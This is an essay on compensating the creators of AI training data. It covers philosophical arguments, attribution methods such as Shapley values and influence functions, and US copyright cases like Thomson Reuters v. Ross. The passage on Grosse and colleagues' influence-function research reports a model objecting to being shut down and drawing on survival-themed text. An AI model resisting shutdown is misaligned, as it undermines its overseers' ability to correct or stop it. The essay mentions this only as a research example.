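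But how much someone adds depends on what other people have done. Suppose only one person has explained an obscure Kenyan tax rule online, and her explanation is worth $1,000 a year to a developer. Her marginal contribution is $1,000 a year. If a stranger then posts an equally good explanation, the developer could do without either one, so the marginal contribution of each falls to zero. It's hard to believe that she now deserves nothing, since her explanation is as good as before and took her just as long to write.

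Clark also takes ownership for granted. A computer may add $100 to a company's output, but we can't say who should get the $100 unless we already know who ought to own the computer. With training data, people disagree about ownership. If writers may withhold their pages, they can be paid for the pages' value; otherwise, that value goes to the developer as profit or to its customers as lower prices.

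The theory works best for engineers, because developers compete to hire them. It is of little use for most web pages. Developers collected those without any market in which writers could ask for a price, so a price of zero is not evidence that the pages added nothing.

### Exploitation

Karl Marx had explained profit in almost the opposite way. Suppose a factory worker needs five hours to produce goods worth a day's wage but works for eight. The employer keeps the product of the other three hours, and the worker accepts this because the employer owns the factory. An annotator paid by the hour fits this description fairly well if labour is the only source of value, but most economists now reject that premise. Artists don't fit it because, as Goetze points out, they don't sell their labour to AI developers and they generally own their tools.

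Marx rejected the idea that workers should receive everything they produce. In his *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), he argued that society should first deduct the cost of replacing equipment, running schools and supporting people who can't work.

Many modern philosophers define exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, a definition that doesn't require Marx's theory of value. Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) is the best-known account. A driver stuck in a snowstorm might agree to pay $2,000 for a tow that normally costs $100. The tow leaves the driver better off, but the tow-truck owner has still exploited them. For Wertheimer, a fair price is roughly the price in a competitive market.

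Developers clearly took advantage of most writers' inability to refuse. Whether this was unfair depends on what a fair deal would have been. Wertheimer's test supports paying what each page would sell for in a competitive market, which is almost nothing for one of thousands of tax pages but a substantial sum for a newspaper's archive. Jonker's argument about weak bargaining power supports paying what the writers could have negotiated as a group. I find the second standard more plausible for writers whose work developers need as a whole.

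### Uninvited benefits

The law of unjust enrichment can make people return a gain they have no good reason to keep, even if they did nothing wrong. If a bank pays $1,000 into the wrong account, the account holder normally has to give it back. But a stranger who washes your windows while you are out can't make you pay, because you had no chance to refuse.

People sometimes owe money for benefits they didn't ask for. A doctor who treats an unconscious stranger can usually charge a reasonable fee, because nobody could ask the patient and most patients would have agreed. A homeowner may also have to pay a window cleaner if they watch the cleaner start work, know that the cleaner expects money and say nothing.

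Nozick uses similar cases against the principle of fairness, which he takes from the philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Rawls and which holds that people who accept the benefits of a joint effort owe their share of the burdens. In one case from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns spending a day playing records and telling stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, because you may never have thought the entertainment worth a day of your time. He adds that someone who throws books into people's houses can't demand payment for them, and that inheriting a language doesn't leave us with a "general floating debt" to society.

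Developers are in a weaker position than the neighbour at the window, because they sent crawlers to fetch the text. If they knew a writer expected payment, they resemble the homeowner who watched the cleaner in silence. Novelists who sell their books expect payment from anyone who wants a copy, whereas the accountant put the post online for free and hoped for clients. A claimant would normally also have to show that the developer gained at their expense, which is hard when the page is still online and its author can't point to a lost client.

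The principle of fairness suits forums better. People answer questions on Stack Overflow partly because strangers have answered theirs. A developer that takes millions of answers and gives nothing back is free-riding on the people who wrote them, particularly if its chatbot then draws people away from the site. The principle would require the developer to contribute too, perhaps by publishing useful fixes or helping to pay for the servers, but it wouldn't obviously require paying each member, since members don't pay each other.

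### How much innovators usually keep

People don't pay for most of the incidental benefits they get from others' activities, which economists call spillovers. When a theatre opens, the restaurant next door gets more customers and owes the theatre nothing. De Jasay's objection to treating every spillover as a debt is that everyone would then own part of everything.

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming have captured about 2.2 per cent of the total surplus from innovation since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They capture about 7 per cent at first, and their advantage then wears off. Most of the rest goes to customers. In the earlier example, the developer kept $1 of the $58 surplus from the illustrator's tax answer, or 1.7 per cent, which would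 be quite ordinary by this estimate.

Nordhaus's estimate is strong evidence that people do not normally receive everything their work adds. Data creators who ask for the full value of their contribution want much more than most inventors get. But the estimate is a better argument for keeping payments modest than for refusing them. Nordhaus measured what inventors receive, which may not be fair, and even a small share can provide some payment. If the 10,000 people who wrote about tax added $1 billion a year to the value of chatbots, a 2.2 per cent share would give them $22 million a year, or $2,200 each. Inventors also have patents to help them collect their share, and data creators can reasonably ask for some comparable way to charge.

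### Rewarding old work or encouraging new work

Patents expire after a fixed number of years, however brilliant the invention was. The usual reason is that the law aims to give inventors enough money to keep inventing. Locke and Clark were instead concerned with desert, or what people have earned by work they have already done. Payments meant to reward past work would often go to different people than payments meant to encourage future work.

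| Person | Payment for desert? | Payment as an incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| A forum member who wrote careful answers in 2014 and then quit | Yes | No |
| A hobbyist who will explain next year's tax changes anyway | Yes, after writing | No |
| A reporter who will cover the changes only for a fee | Yes, after writing | Yes |
| An accountant who knows how audits go but has never written about them | No | Yes, if a fee would persuade them to write |

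A developer with $1 million to spend on incentives would give most of it to people like the accountant in the last row. The forum member would get nothing, however much the model had learned from their old answers.

The two arguments overlap more where writers relied on being able to charge. A novelist who spent three years on a book expected to control who copied it. If the law let developers ignore that expectation, other novelists might not spend that long on a book. Incentives can therefore justify paying for some work that is already finished, but they give little reason to pay for forum answers whose writers expected no money.

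*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) takes the forward-looking view and favours paying creators for valuable contributions to future training data. It also warns that people might submit large amounts of machine-made content to get a bigger share, so a platform would need a reliable way to detect such content. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) raises the possibility that payment could harm the people it is meant to help. For example, if a fee persuades illustrators to supply better drawings, they may lose more commissions to the resulting model. Anyone who wants to keep illustrators in work would then have to reconsider payment, though some might still favour it because they think illustrators deserve to be paid.

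### Payment or permission

Many creators object more to not being asked than to not being paid. Their slogan is "consent, credit and compensation", which *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) traces to Monica Boța-Moisin, who coined it in 2017 to protect Indigenous people's cultural property. Participants in *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a study of queer and disabled fiction writers, agreed that developers should not train on copyrighted creative work without both consent and compensation.

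Consent and compensation are easy to confuse because most creators received neither. A novelist who would have accepted $500 has mainly lost $500. If a novelist would have refused any sum, paying her afterwards does not make up for using her work without consent.

Goetze puts consent at the centre of the case against developers. Artists who shared pictures expected other people to learn from them, but did not expect a company to collect them in bulk and build a competing product. Similarly, people who post family news for their friends don't expect advertisers to study it. Consent explains why a student can learn from the accountant's post without asking while OpenAI needs permission, which the argument from labour alone explains less well. But the argument from consent depends on what people expected when they posted, and expectations change. Someone who publishes a page today, knows about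 AI crawlers and could easily block them has a weaker complaint than someone who posted in 2014.

A further question is who should be able to refuse the use of work for training. The philosopher James McIntyre compares websites to art galleries, which may admit visitors but ban photography. A website could likewise admit readers but keep out crawlers. In *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026), Jonas Bozenhard objects that this gives the power to refuse to the site's owner, who may not be the creator. Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts dating back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out. Artists can't easily leave these platforms because they need the audience.

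Bozenhard would base restrictions on the idea that human artists, unlike models, can answer for how they use other people's work. If a painter copies a rival too closely, we can blame the painter and ask for reasons. This difference is real, but it seems less important given that the developer chooses the training data and can answer for that choice. Bozenhard replies that responsibility may then be spread too widely, and accepts that nobody has yet turned the idea into a workable property right.

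The distinction between payment and permission matters because the remedies can conflict. If creators object to not being paid, a statutory licence could address this by letting developers use everything at a set price. If they object to not being asked, the same licence would make matters worse by removing their power to refuse. Developers would instead need to ask first, and perhaps to stop using models trained on work whose creators had said no.

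A voluntary deal can give people both a choice and payment. HarperCollins let non-fiction authors choose whether to license their books for AI training, for a fee of several thousand dollars to be split between author and publisher. *Precarity and Solidarity* cautiously supports such deals as long as they remain voluntary. The power to refuse also helps people get paid, which is one reason *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) describes consent and control as a prerequisite for compensation. Refusing would do little for the accountant, because the accountant's post is easy to replace.

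Goetze doubts that royalties would remedy the injustice, because artists would still lose their chances to earn a living. This is probably right, but asking artists for permission wouldn't remedy it either. The illustrator in Ohio could refuse to license any drawings and still lose commissions to a model trained on the work of illustrators who agreed.

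## Whether each contribution can be measured

A developer that pays the illustrators who agreed to the use of their work still has to decide how much each of them gets. This is partly a technical problem, because training combines billions of documents into one set of weights, so individual contributions are hard to separate. But people can disagree about the right shares even when they know exactly what each contributor added.

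### Dividing $100 among three contributors

Suppose two accountants, A and B, have written similar explanations of the home-office rule, and a developer, C, can train a model on them. The model earns $100 if it is trained on both explanations and $90 if it is trained on only one, because the second adds just a few details. Earning any money requires the developer and at least one of the explanations.

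A's marginal contribution is $10, since the total falls from $100 to $90 when A leaves. B's is also $10, and the developer's is $100. These add up to $120, but there is only $100 to share. If the developer pays each accountant $10, it keeps $80 that it could not have earned without at least one of them.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this problem by averaging what each contributor adds over all six orders in which the three could arrive. If the developer, C, comes first and A second, A adds $90 and B then adds $10. If C comes last, the accountants add nothing and C adds $100. In total, A adds $90 once, $10 twice and nothing three times, which averages about $18.33. B gets the same and C gets about $63.33, so the shares add up to $100.

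The general formula, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) gives it, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ V(S with i) − V(S) ]

where φᵢ is the payment to contributor i, n is the number of contributors and V(S) is what a group S earns. The sum covers every group that leaves out i, and |S| is the group's size. The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller whole number, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For A, the group containing only C gives 1/6 × $90 = $15, the group of B and C gives 1/3 × $10 = $3.33, and the other groups give nothing.

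Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It divides all the credit, gives equal shares to people who contribute equally, gives nothing to someone who adds nothing, and gives each person the same total whether people divide the credit for two tasks together or separately. These conditions are attractive, but they don't specify who counts as a contributor.

If the two accountants form a union and act as one, the union and the developer are both indispensable, and each gets $50. Together, the accountants gain $13.33 for the same work. The developer could respond by counting its engineers and its investors separately. If neither group can do without the other, there are three indispensable contributors, including the union, and each gets a third.

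| Rule and contributors | Accountants together | Developer's side |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | $20.00 | $100.00 |
| Shapley value, A, B and C separate | $36.67 | $63.33 |
| Shapley value, accountants as one | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Shapley value, accountants as one, engineers and investors separate | $33.33 | $66.67 |

The philosopher Tom Mulligan (2026), in *AI distribution and Shapley value*, describes using the Shapley value to separate what developers add to a model, such as its final training on good answers, from what others or the public at large add, such as algorithms and training data. If this method is used to decide what AI companies deserve, the result will depend heavily on whether the public counts as one contributor or many millions.

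### Data Shapley

In the example I made up what each group would earn. A developer would have to find out, in principle by training a separate model for every possible group of sources. Three contributors form eight groups, counting the empty one, but 20 sources form more than a million. If every run cost $2.75 million, as Olmo 3's did, the full calculation would cost about $2.9 trillion.

Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed a cheaper version, Data Shapley, in 2019. It works as follows:

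1. Put the pieces of data in a random order.
2. Add them one at a time, retrain the model and record how much its test score changes.
3. Stop early if further data barely changes the score.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the results for each piece.

Ghorbani and Zou checked the values by removing the highest-scoring data and retraining. Performance fell faster than when they removed the data with the largest marginal contributions. This is good evidence that the values measure something real, but the models were small, such as ones that predict disease from patient records.

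*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* applies the idea to language models using 64 random orders of the sources, and reuses the result whenever the same group comes up again. With 20 sources, this takes at most 1,280 training runs, which would still cost up to $3.5 billion if each cost as much as Olmo 3's. The paper therefore uses small stand-in models, so its payments are right only if each source helps a large model as much as it helps a small one.

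Sampling also adds error. In the three-person example, an estimate of A's share from 64 random orders would typically be about $4 above or below the true value of $18.33. Halving that error would take four times as many orders.

A developer also has to choose what to measure. Data Shapley divides a test score, but nobody knows exactly how many dollars a point on a test is worth. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) notes that the value of data varies with the buyer, the use and the other data the buyer already has. A page about Kenyan tax might be worth a lot to a company selling chatbots in Nairobi and almost nothing to one selling a coding assistant.

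### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate what would happen if a developer gave one training page slightly more or less weight, without training the model again. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought this older statistical tool into modern machine learning in 2017. To estimate how the accountant's 2014 post affected ChatGPT's reply to the illustrator, an engineer at OpenAI would:

1. Work out which small changes to the model's weights would make the reply more probable.
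2. Work out which way training on the post pushes the weights.
3. Adjust for how strongly the rest of the training data resists each change.
4. Check how far the adjusted push points in the direction that favours the reply.

In symbols,

influence ≈ gᵣ · H⁻¹gₚ

where gᵣ is the direction from the first step, gₚ is the direction from the second, and H describes the resistance. For a model with a billion weights, H is a table with a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

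Koh and Liang tested their estimates by removing individual images from the training data of small image classifiers and retraining, and found that the estimates were close to the real changes. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found in 2020 that such estimates were often unreliable for deeper networks, partly because the method assumes that training has reached a stable best point, which is rarely true of a large model.

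Researchers have nevertheless applied the method to fairly large language models. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used it on models with up to 52 billion weights, though they searched only part of the training data. In 2024 Tyler Chang and colleagues applied it to a model with 8 billion weights and searched the whole of a 160-billion-token collection. GPT-6 Astra's training text is more than 60 times as large as that collection. Checking the estimate for each page would require retraining a model of this size thousands of times, which the estimates are meant to avoid.

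Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, review this work and conclude that methods based on cause and effect still require too much computation to be practical at the scale of large language models. They also report doubts about how well influence functions perform and what they reflect.

Even a perfect influence function would share the weakness of marginal contribution, because each person who wrote down a widely repeated rule would score close to zero. A page that made the right answer less likely would have a negative score, and the designers of a payment scheme would have to decide whether its author gets nothing or loses money earned elsewhere.

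### Keeping score during training

A third approach, described in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) by Jiachen Wang, Ruoxi Jia and colleagues, measures contributions while the model is training. The model learns in many small steps, each from a small batch of text. At every step, the method estimates how much each passage in the batch improved the model's predictions on a chosen set of test passages. It then adds up these estimates for each passage over the whole run.

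This takes much less computation because, over one tiny step, the effects of the passages roughly add together. A passage's contribution then hardly depends on which others are in the batch, so the method doesn't need to try different groups. In its most efficient form, it adds very little computation to training. Wang and colleagues tested it on models with at most a few hundred million weights.

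The drawback of this saving is that the scores describe only one training run. Suppose the model trains on A's explanation of a rule in the first week and on B's nearly identical one in the tenth. A's explanation may improve the model a lot and B's almost not at all, because the model has already learned the rule. If the order were reversed, B would get most of the credit. Such scores are fine for an engineer who wants to know what happened in that run, but it would be odd to pay A more than B because of the random order of the training data.

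The scores also depend on the test passages, which the developer has to choose before training starts. A test set with plenty of computer code would favour programmers over accountants. *Market Design for AI* (2026) notes that Data Shapley and influence functions take the dataset as fixed, a limit that all of these methods share. They can help divide the credit for existing pages, but they can't show what the accountant would write next year for a fee.

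### Influence and resemblance

A page can resemble a model's reply without having influenced it. Wührl and colleagues therefore separate methods that look for similar text from methods that estimate causes. Similarity takes far fewer resources to check and is easier to understand, since a page that did influence the reply may seem to have nothing to do with it.

When Chang and colleagues traced facts such as where somebody was born, an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while their influence method was better at finding passages that changed the model's prediction. The two sets of passages became more alike as models grew and trained on more text. This gives some hope that a keyword search could stand in for an influence estimate, which takes more computation.

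Grosse and colleagues found that a model's size also affected which passages influenced it most. They examined a reply in which a model objected to being shut down. The most influential passages for a model with 810 million weights mainly shared words with the reply, while those for the largest model were more often about survival. A writer's idea could therefore affect a large model's output even if a search found no phrase in common.

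Resemblance can still be the better basis for payment when the aim is to compensate for lost sales. A novelist loses sales to a close imitation of her book whether the model learned the plot from the book, from reviews or from fan fiction. Influence on the model matters more when the aim is to reward people for making it useful, including a forum member whose clear writing helped the model learn to explain things.

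### Pricing groups of data by the training mixture

In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez and Glen Weyl think developers can avoid measuring individual pages. They concede that the valuation methods researchers have proposed so far are impractical, but argue that every training run already produces the two things needed to set prices. Scaling laws show how much money there is to divide, and the data mixture, meaning the proportions of each kind of text, shows how to divide it.

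A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's errors to its size and the amount of data it trains on. A common form is

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, and developers estimate it and the other constants from past training runs. The last term shows how much error is due to having too little data. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) treats such laws as AI's equivalent of the formulas economists use to relate a factory's output to its workers and machines.

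Weyl and Castro Fernandez combine these estimates with economic theory to find data's share of a model's value. On the standard theory, if 1 per cent more data would raise the value of a model by 0.2 per cent, 20 per cent of the income should go to data. If the model earned $1 billion a year, data's share would be $200 million.

The $200 million can be divided according to the mixture of training data. If a developer has chosen the best possible mixture, it can't improve the model by swapping a few tokens of web text for a few tokens of code. The last token of each kind must then be worth the same, so every token gets the same price and the money is split in proportion to each kind's share of the tokens. With Olmo 3's proportions, about $152 million would go to web pages, $27 million to academic PDFs and $14 million to code.

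Developers could do this calculation at little expense, and it would give them a reason to pay more for the kinds of text they use most. RadicalxChange adds that payments would go to data that measurably improves a model, which would show people what is worth creating next. But the $152 million for web pages would be split among 3.15 billion documents, or about five cents each. The accountant would probably rather the money went to a data union that could bargain or fund new writing.

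Wikipedia and Wikibooks would receive $80,000. That may be a fair price for the last few Wikipedia articles, since many of the same facts appear elsewhere on the web, but it is probably a poor measure of what the model gained from Wikipedia as a whole. The method has the same problem as Clark's theory of wages, because both price every unit at the value of the last one.

Scarce text is a partial exception. A developer that can't find enough Swahili text can train a model on the same pages repeatedly. Across more than 2,000 training runs, Sedova, Seto and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* that a model could usefully train on scarce sources 15 to 20 times. If each use counted towards payment, a Swahili page used 15 times would earn 15 times as much as an English page used once.

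The $200 million figure is even less certain than how it is divided. Scaling laws predict loss, and a slightly lower loss could make a chatbot much more useful or hardly change what customers will pay. Under the standard theory, the shares also add up to the whole income only if doubling every input would double the model's value. *The Economics of AI Training Data* lists estimating data's contribution to production as an open problem.

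### How accurate the mixture laws are

An ordinary scaling law treats all text alike. To find the best mixture, researchers add the share of each source to the formula. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, proposed

L = E + 1 ÷ Σ(Cᵢ × hᵢ^γᵢ) + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where hᵢ is source i's share of the mixture, and Cᵢ and γᵢ describe how much that source helps with the kind of text the developer cares about. They estimated the constants from models with 412 million to 1.4 billion weights, then predicted the loss of models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights.

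The predictions were close, with average errors on the larger models of between about 0.3 and 2.5 per cent for web text, books, scientific papers and code. However, Shukor and colleagues tested only one mixture at 7 billion weights, and the small runs together took about four times as much computing as that large run.

A small error in predicted loss can also cause a large error in someone's pay. If a model has a loss of 2.00 with newspapers in the mixture and 2.02 without them, newspapers lower the loss by 0.02. But if each prediction can be wrong by 1 per cent, the estimated reduction could be anywhere from about −0.02 to 0.06. The errors may partly cancel if both predictions are too high or both too low, but testing how well a law predicts total loss does not show that they do.

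Shukor and colleagues also fitted a more flexible law, in which the best data mixture changes with model size. It fitted the small models better, but on code its error for larger models was 2.51 per cent, against 1.17 per cent for the simpler law. Programmers' share of the data payments would stay the same as models grew under the simpler law, but could rise or fall under the flexible one.

In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) offer a theory of why sources affect each other. Most kinds of text teach the same basic skills, such as grammar and simple logic, but differ in their rare, specialised knowledge. A model with limited capacity can't learn all of that knowledge, so adding more code may crowd out some knowledge of tax law. Their scaling law had a lower average error than earlier ones with fewer adjustable constants, and they used it to find good mixtures for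 models larger than those used to fit it.

This makes it more plausible that mixture laws will work for the largest models, but it also means that the value of tax writing depends on how much code the developer uses, which accountants don't control. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey published shortly before Dai and Zheng's paper, describes most results based on scaling laws as rough curve fitting that gives little precise guidance on how to divide data and computing between sources. The laws are probably accurate enough for choosing a mixture, where a small error does little harm, but they are much less suitable for settling a $10 million dispute between two publishers.

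### Copies and other ways to cheat

Payment gives people a reason to change what the developer measures. Suppose accountant A is the only writer, and A and the developer each get $50 of the $100 under the Shapley value. Somebody then copies A's post and enters the copy as a separate contribution. The model is no better, but A and the copier now get $16.67 each and the developer gets $66.67. If the developer made the copy itself, it would get $83.33.

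*Rethinking Data Value* (2025) shows that this can happen whenever a valuation ignores where data came from, and that it could discourage people from supplying original work. The paper proposes averaging only over orders in which an original arrives before anything made from it. An exact copy then earns nothing because it adds nothing to the original. A useful translation would still earn something for what the translator added.

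The remedy requires knowing which version came first. Wührl and colleagues likewise recommend crediting the oldest of several similar sources, so that people have no reason to make copies. Current practice can make that difficult. The Olmo team, for example, kept the most recently fetched version of near-identical pages.

Developers could also use models to rewrite other people's pages and count the result as their own data. In the experiments by Roberts and colleagues described earlier, the best mixture for general web text contained up to 32 per cent rewrites. Under pricing by mixture, almost a third of the data payment could go back to the developer. Wührl and colleagues argue that machine-made text should still carry a debt to its source text, since a developer could otherwise avoid that debt by passing new data through an intermediate model.

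The mixture is easy to manipulate once payments depend on it. At present a developer has an incentive to choose the proportions that make the best model. If it had to pay newspapers according to their share, it might use slightly less newspaper text or relabel some articles as general web text. Writers paid per token could also cheat by padding their pages. Outside auditors could catch some of this, but they would need access to training records that developers now keep secret.

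### What outsiders can't see

An accountant who wants to know whether OpenAI used the 2014 post can't calculate the post's influence, because that requires the model's weights and training data. Outsiders can't apply the mixture method either, because OpenAI doesn't publish the proportions of its sources. They can prompt the model with the start of a passage and check whether it continues word for word. If it does, that is good evidence that the words were in the training data, though perhaps in a quotation on another site. Failure shows very little, since models learn from far more text than they can reproduce.

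Disclosure would be of limited help, because records of the data's origin often go missing before it reaches the developer. Jia and colleagues found that data loses its history as it passes between companies, so nobody can audit royalties or send them to the right person. California legislators have considered A.B. 412, a bill that would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls compliance practically impossible in an article in Techdirt's *ai training* archive. He points out that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works and that software companies can register code without revealing it to the public.

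Mullin's objection is strong against requiring developers to name the owner of every page, but much weaker against requiring them to publish the proportions of each kind of text, since they have to choose those before training.

Private archives raise the opposite problem, because the seller is the one keeping data secret. A newspaper doesn't want to hand over its archive before a developer pays, but the developer wants to test it first. Li, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace*, propose trial runs on small samples that stay on the sellers' own computers. These trials let them predict which combinations of data would work well. This could help with sales of new material, but not with pages that developers have already collected.

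### Different measures for different purposes

The copyright scholar Matthew Sag argues that no reliable technique can trace which works influenced an output, so a licensing body for language models could not tie payment to use, as songwriters' royalty societies do. His judgement is fair for a reply that draws on everything a large model has learned. It doesn't rule out payment for broad groups of data, and some AI products are much easier to trace.

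When a chatbot searches the web before it replies, it can record which pages it opened. Wührl and colleagues report that ProRata, which runs an "answer engine", agreed to pay Danish news publishers on this basis. The publishers' organisation represents 99 per cent of the Danish news industry and controls which articles ProRata may use. How much an article contributed is still open to dispute, because the model may already have learned its contents, and it can misstate an article that it cites.

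Developers could also build models that are easier to trace. In one design that Wührl and colleagues describe, developers train separate parts of a model on separate owners' data, and a small program called a router selects which parts to use for each reply. The router's selections give a rough record of whose data helped. A developer would have to plan this before training, and the record would identify a publisher's collection rather than a single article.

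Wührl and colleagues argue that no single attribution method suits every purpose. A fiction writer may allow training only if paid, while an academic may charge nothing but want citations. Programmers may care whether a model has reused their way of solving a problem, even if every line of code looks different. If a free dataset's licence requires only acknowledgement, it is enough to know that the developer used it. The people affected should therefore agree on what attribution is for before choosing a method.

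This is sound advice, and it explains why some disagreements between methods are harmless. Suppose a similarity search credits the tax site that copied the accountant's post, an influence function assigns both pages almost no credit, and the mixture method assigns each page five cents. The search would still help the illustrator, who wants a page where she can check the rule. The mixture method might be good enough for setting a data union's budget. Only somebody who wanted to pay the accountant the exact value of the post would have to decide which of the three was right.

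Wührl and colleagues imagine a writing assistant that combines several methods. Its developer pays a fee for everything in the training data, and authors get a small extra payment when the assistant suggests something close to a rare element of their work, such as an unusual plot, but nothing for common phrases. This would make the assistant more expensive, but users would know when they were borrowing and from whom. The assistant would also need to recognise a similar plot in different words, quickly and across billions of documents. Wührl and colleagues know of only one tool that matches a model's replies to its training data as the model writes them, and it finds only exact wording.

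## American copyright lawsuits over training

American judges have ruled on AI training without working out what any book or web page contributed to a model. They haven't needed to, because compensation under copyright isn't proportional to contribution. A writer who sues a developer has to show that the developer copied protected material, and the developer can argue that the copying was fair use. Spending longer on a work doesn't strengthen the author's case on either point.

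### Originality instead of effort

In Feist v. Rural (1991), the Supreme Court rejected the simplest labour argument, that the work of collecting facts earns the collector a copyright in the collection. Some lower courts had accepted this argument, which was known as "sweat of the brow". Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its customers. After Rural refused permission, Feist copied the listings into a directory that covered a larger area. The Court held that Rural had no copyright in the listings, because putting everybody's name, town and number in alphabetical order took no creativity.

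Justice Sandra Day O'Connor admitted that it "may seem unfair" when others use the fruit of a compiler's labour without paying. But the main aim of copyright, she wrote, is "not to reward the labor of authors" but to promote progress. She traced the originality requirement to the Constitution, so Congress probably can't remove it by amending the Copyright Act. Congress might still be able to create some other right for people who collect facts.

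Much of what a model learns from text consists of facts, grammar and ways of solving problems, which copyright doesn't protect however much work went into discovering them. Suppose an accountant spends 200 hours finding the property-tax rate in every Ohio county and lists the rates alphabetically by county. Under Feist, a developer can train on the list without infringing copyright. If the accountant spends ten minutes writing a comic poem about home offices, copyright covers the poem's wording but not the tax rule it describes.

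Copyright requires so little creativity that nearly all blog posts and forum answers have enough. But writers generally have to register American works before they can sue, and those who register too late can't claim statutory damages, which are set within a legal range and don't require proof of loss. The accountant who explained the home-office rule in 2014 almost certainly never registered the post. In a lawsuit, the accountant would have to prove a loss, or a profit that OpenAI made from the infringement, which again raises the problem of measuring one page's contribution.

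### The four fair use factors

Fair use is the American rule that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors:

1. The purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original.
2. The type of work, since copyright protects a novel more strongly than a factual report.
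3. How much of the work the user took.
4. The harm to the market for the work, including the harm that would follow if many people did the same.

Most of these factors favour a critic who quotes three lines of a poem to mock it and weigh against a website that posts the whole poem for free. AI training is harder to judge because developers copy whole works but usually show their customers something else. Courts tend to give the most weight to the purpose of the use and the market harm, and the author's effort is not one of the factors.

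### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers pay to search. It contains court opinions, which nobody owns, and headnotes, which are summaries of the legal points in an opinion. Thomson Reuters's editors write the headnotes, normally in no more than 800 characters, and link each one to the passage it summarises.

Ross Intelligence, founded by three computer science students from the University of Toronto, wanted to build a program that would answer lawyers' questions, asked in ordinary English, with passages from about ten million court opinions. The program had to learn which passages answer which questions, but it was not generative AI, because it never wrote anything itself.

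Ross hired LegalEase Solutions to produce training examples. LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages that the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. They based many of the questions on headnotes. Suppose a headnote stated that a taxpayer can't deduct a room where the family also eats. A memo writer could turn this into the question "Can a taxpayer deduct a room where the family also eats?" and label the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote as great. The passages labelled great were most often the ones Westlaw had linked, so the program also learned from the editors' judgement about which passage stated which rule. That judgement was probably at least as useful to Ross as the headnotes' wording, but the court ruled on the wording.

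Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled, even though the questions differed a good deal from the opinions. Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge hearing the case in a lower court, compared the texts and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of them. He had left most of the dispute to a jury in 2023, but changed his mind in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (Bibas, 2025). His decision was the first by an American court on fair use of AI training data, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*.

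The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed with the result on September 29, 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original, regardless of how long they took to write, because the editors had decided which legal issue each would cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to word them. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes her conclusion that these choices showed the "minimal 'creative spark'" the law requires.

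*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the rest of the opinion factor by factor. Ross had argued that Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, while Ross used them only in training. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference, but both companies ultimately used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. The court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

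Ross also relied on older decisions that had let Google scan whole libraries to build a search tool for books, and had let software companies copy code when they needed it to make programs work together. The Third Circuit replied that Google's tool didn't replace the books and could even help to sell them, whereas Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. The court also reasoned that Ross didn't need the headnotes, since its contractors could have written questions from the free opinions. They used the headnotes because it was quicker, and the court said that ease, unlike necessity, doesn't justify copying.

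The type of work slightly favoured Ross, because headnotes are published and largely factual. On the amount taken, Ross pointed out that it had used only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,000, presumably every headnote at issue and not just the 2,243. The court answered that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed. Bibas had counted this factor in Ross's favour, because Ross's customers never saw a headnote.

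The market harm was easy to identify. Ross advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw at a similar price, its executives hoped it would be a substitute, and some law firms switched to it. Ross lost despite arguing that its copying would give more people access to the law and that a ruling against it would stall AI development.

The victory may not be worth much money to Thomson Reuters. Ross shut down its product in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, and the ruling settles only part of the case. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has also asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question".

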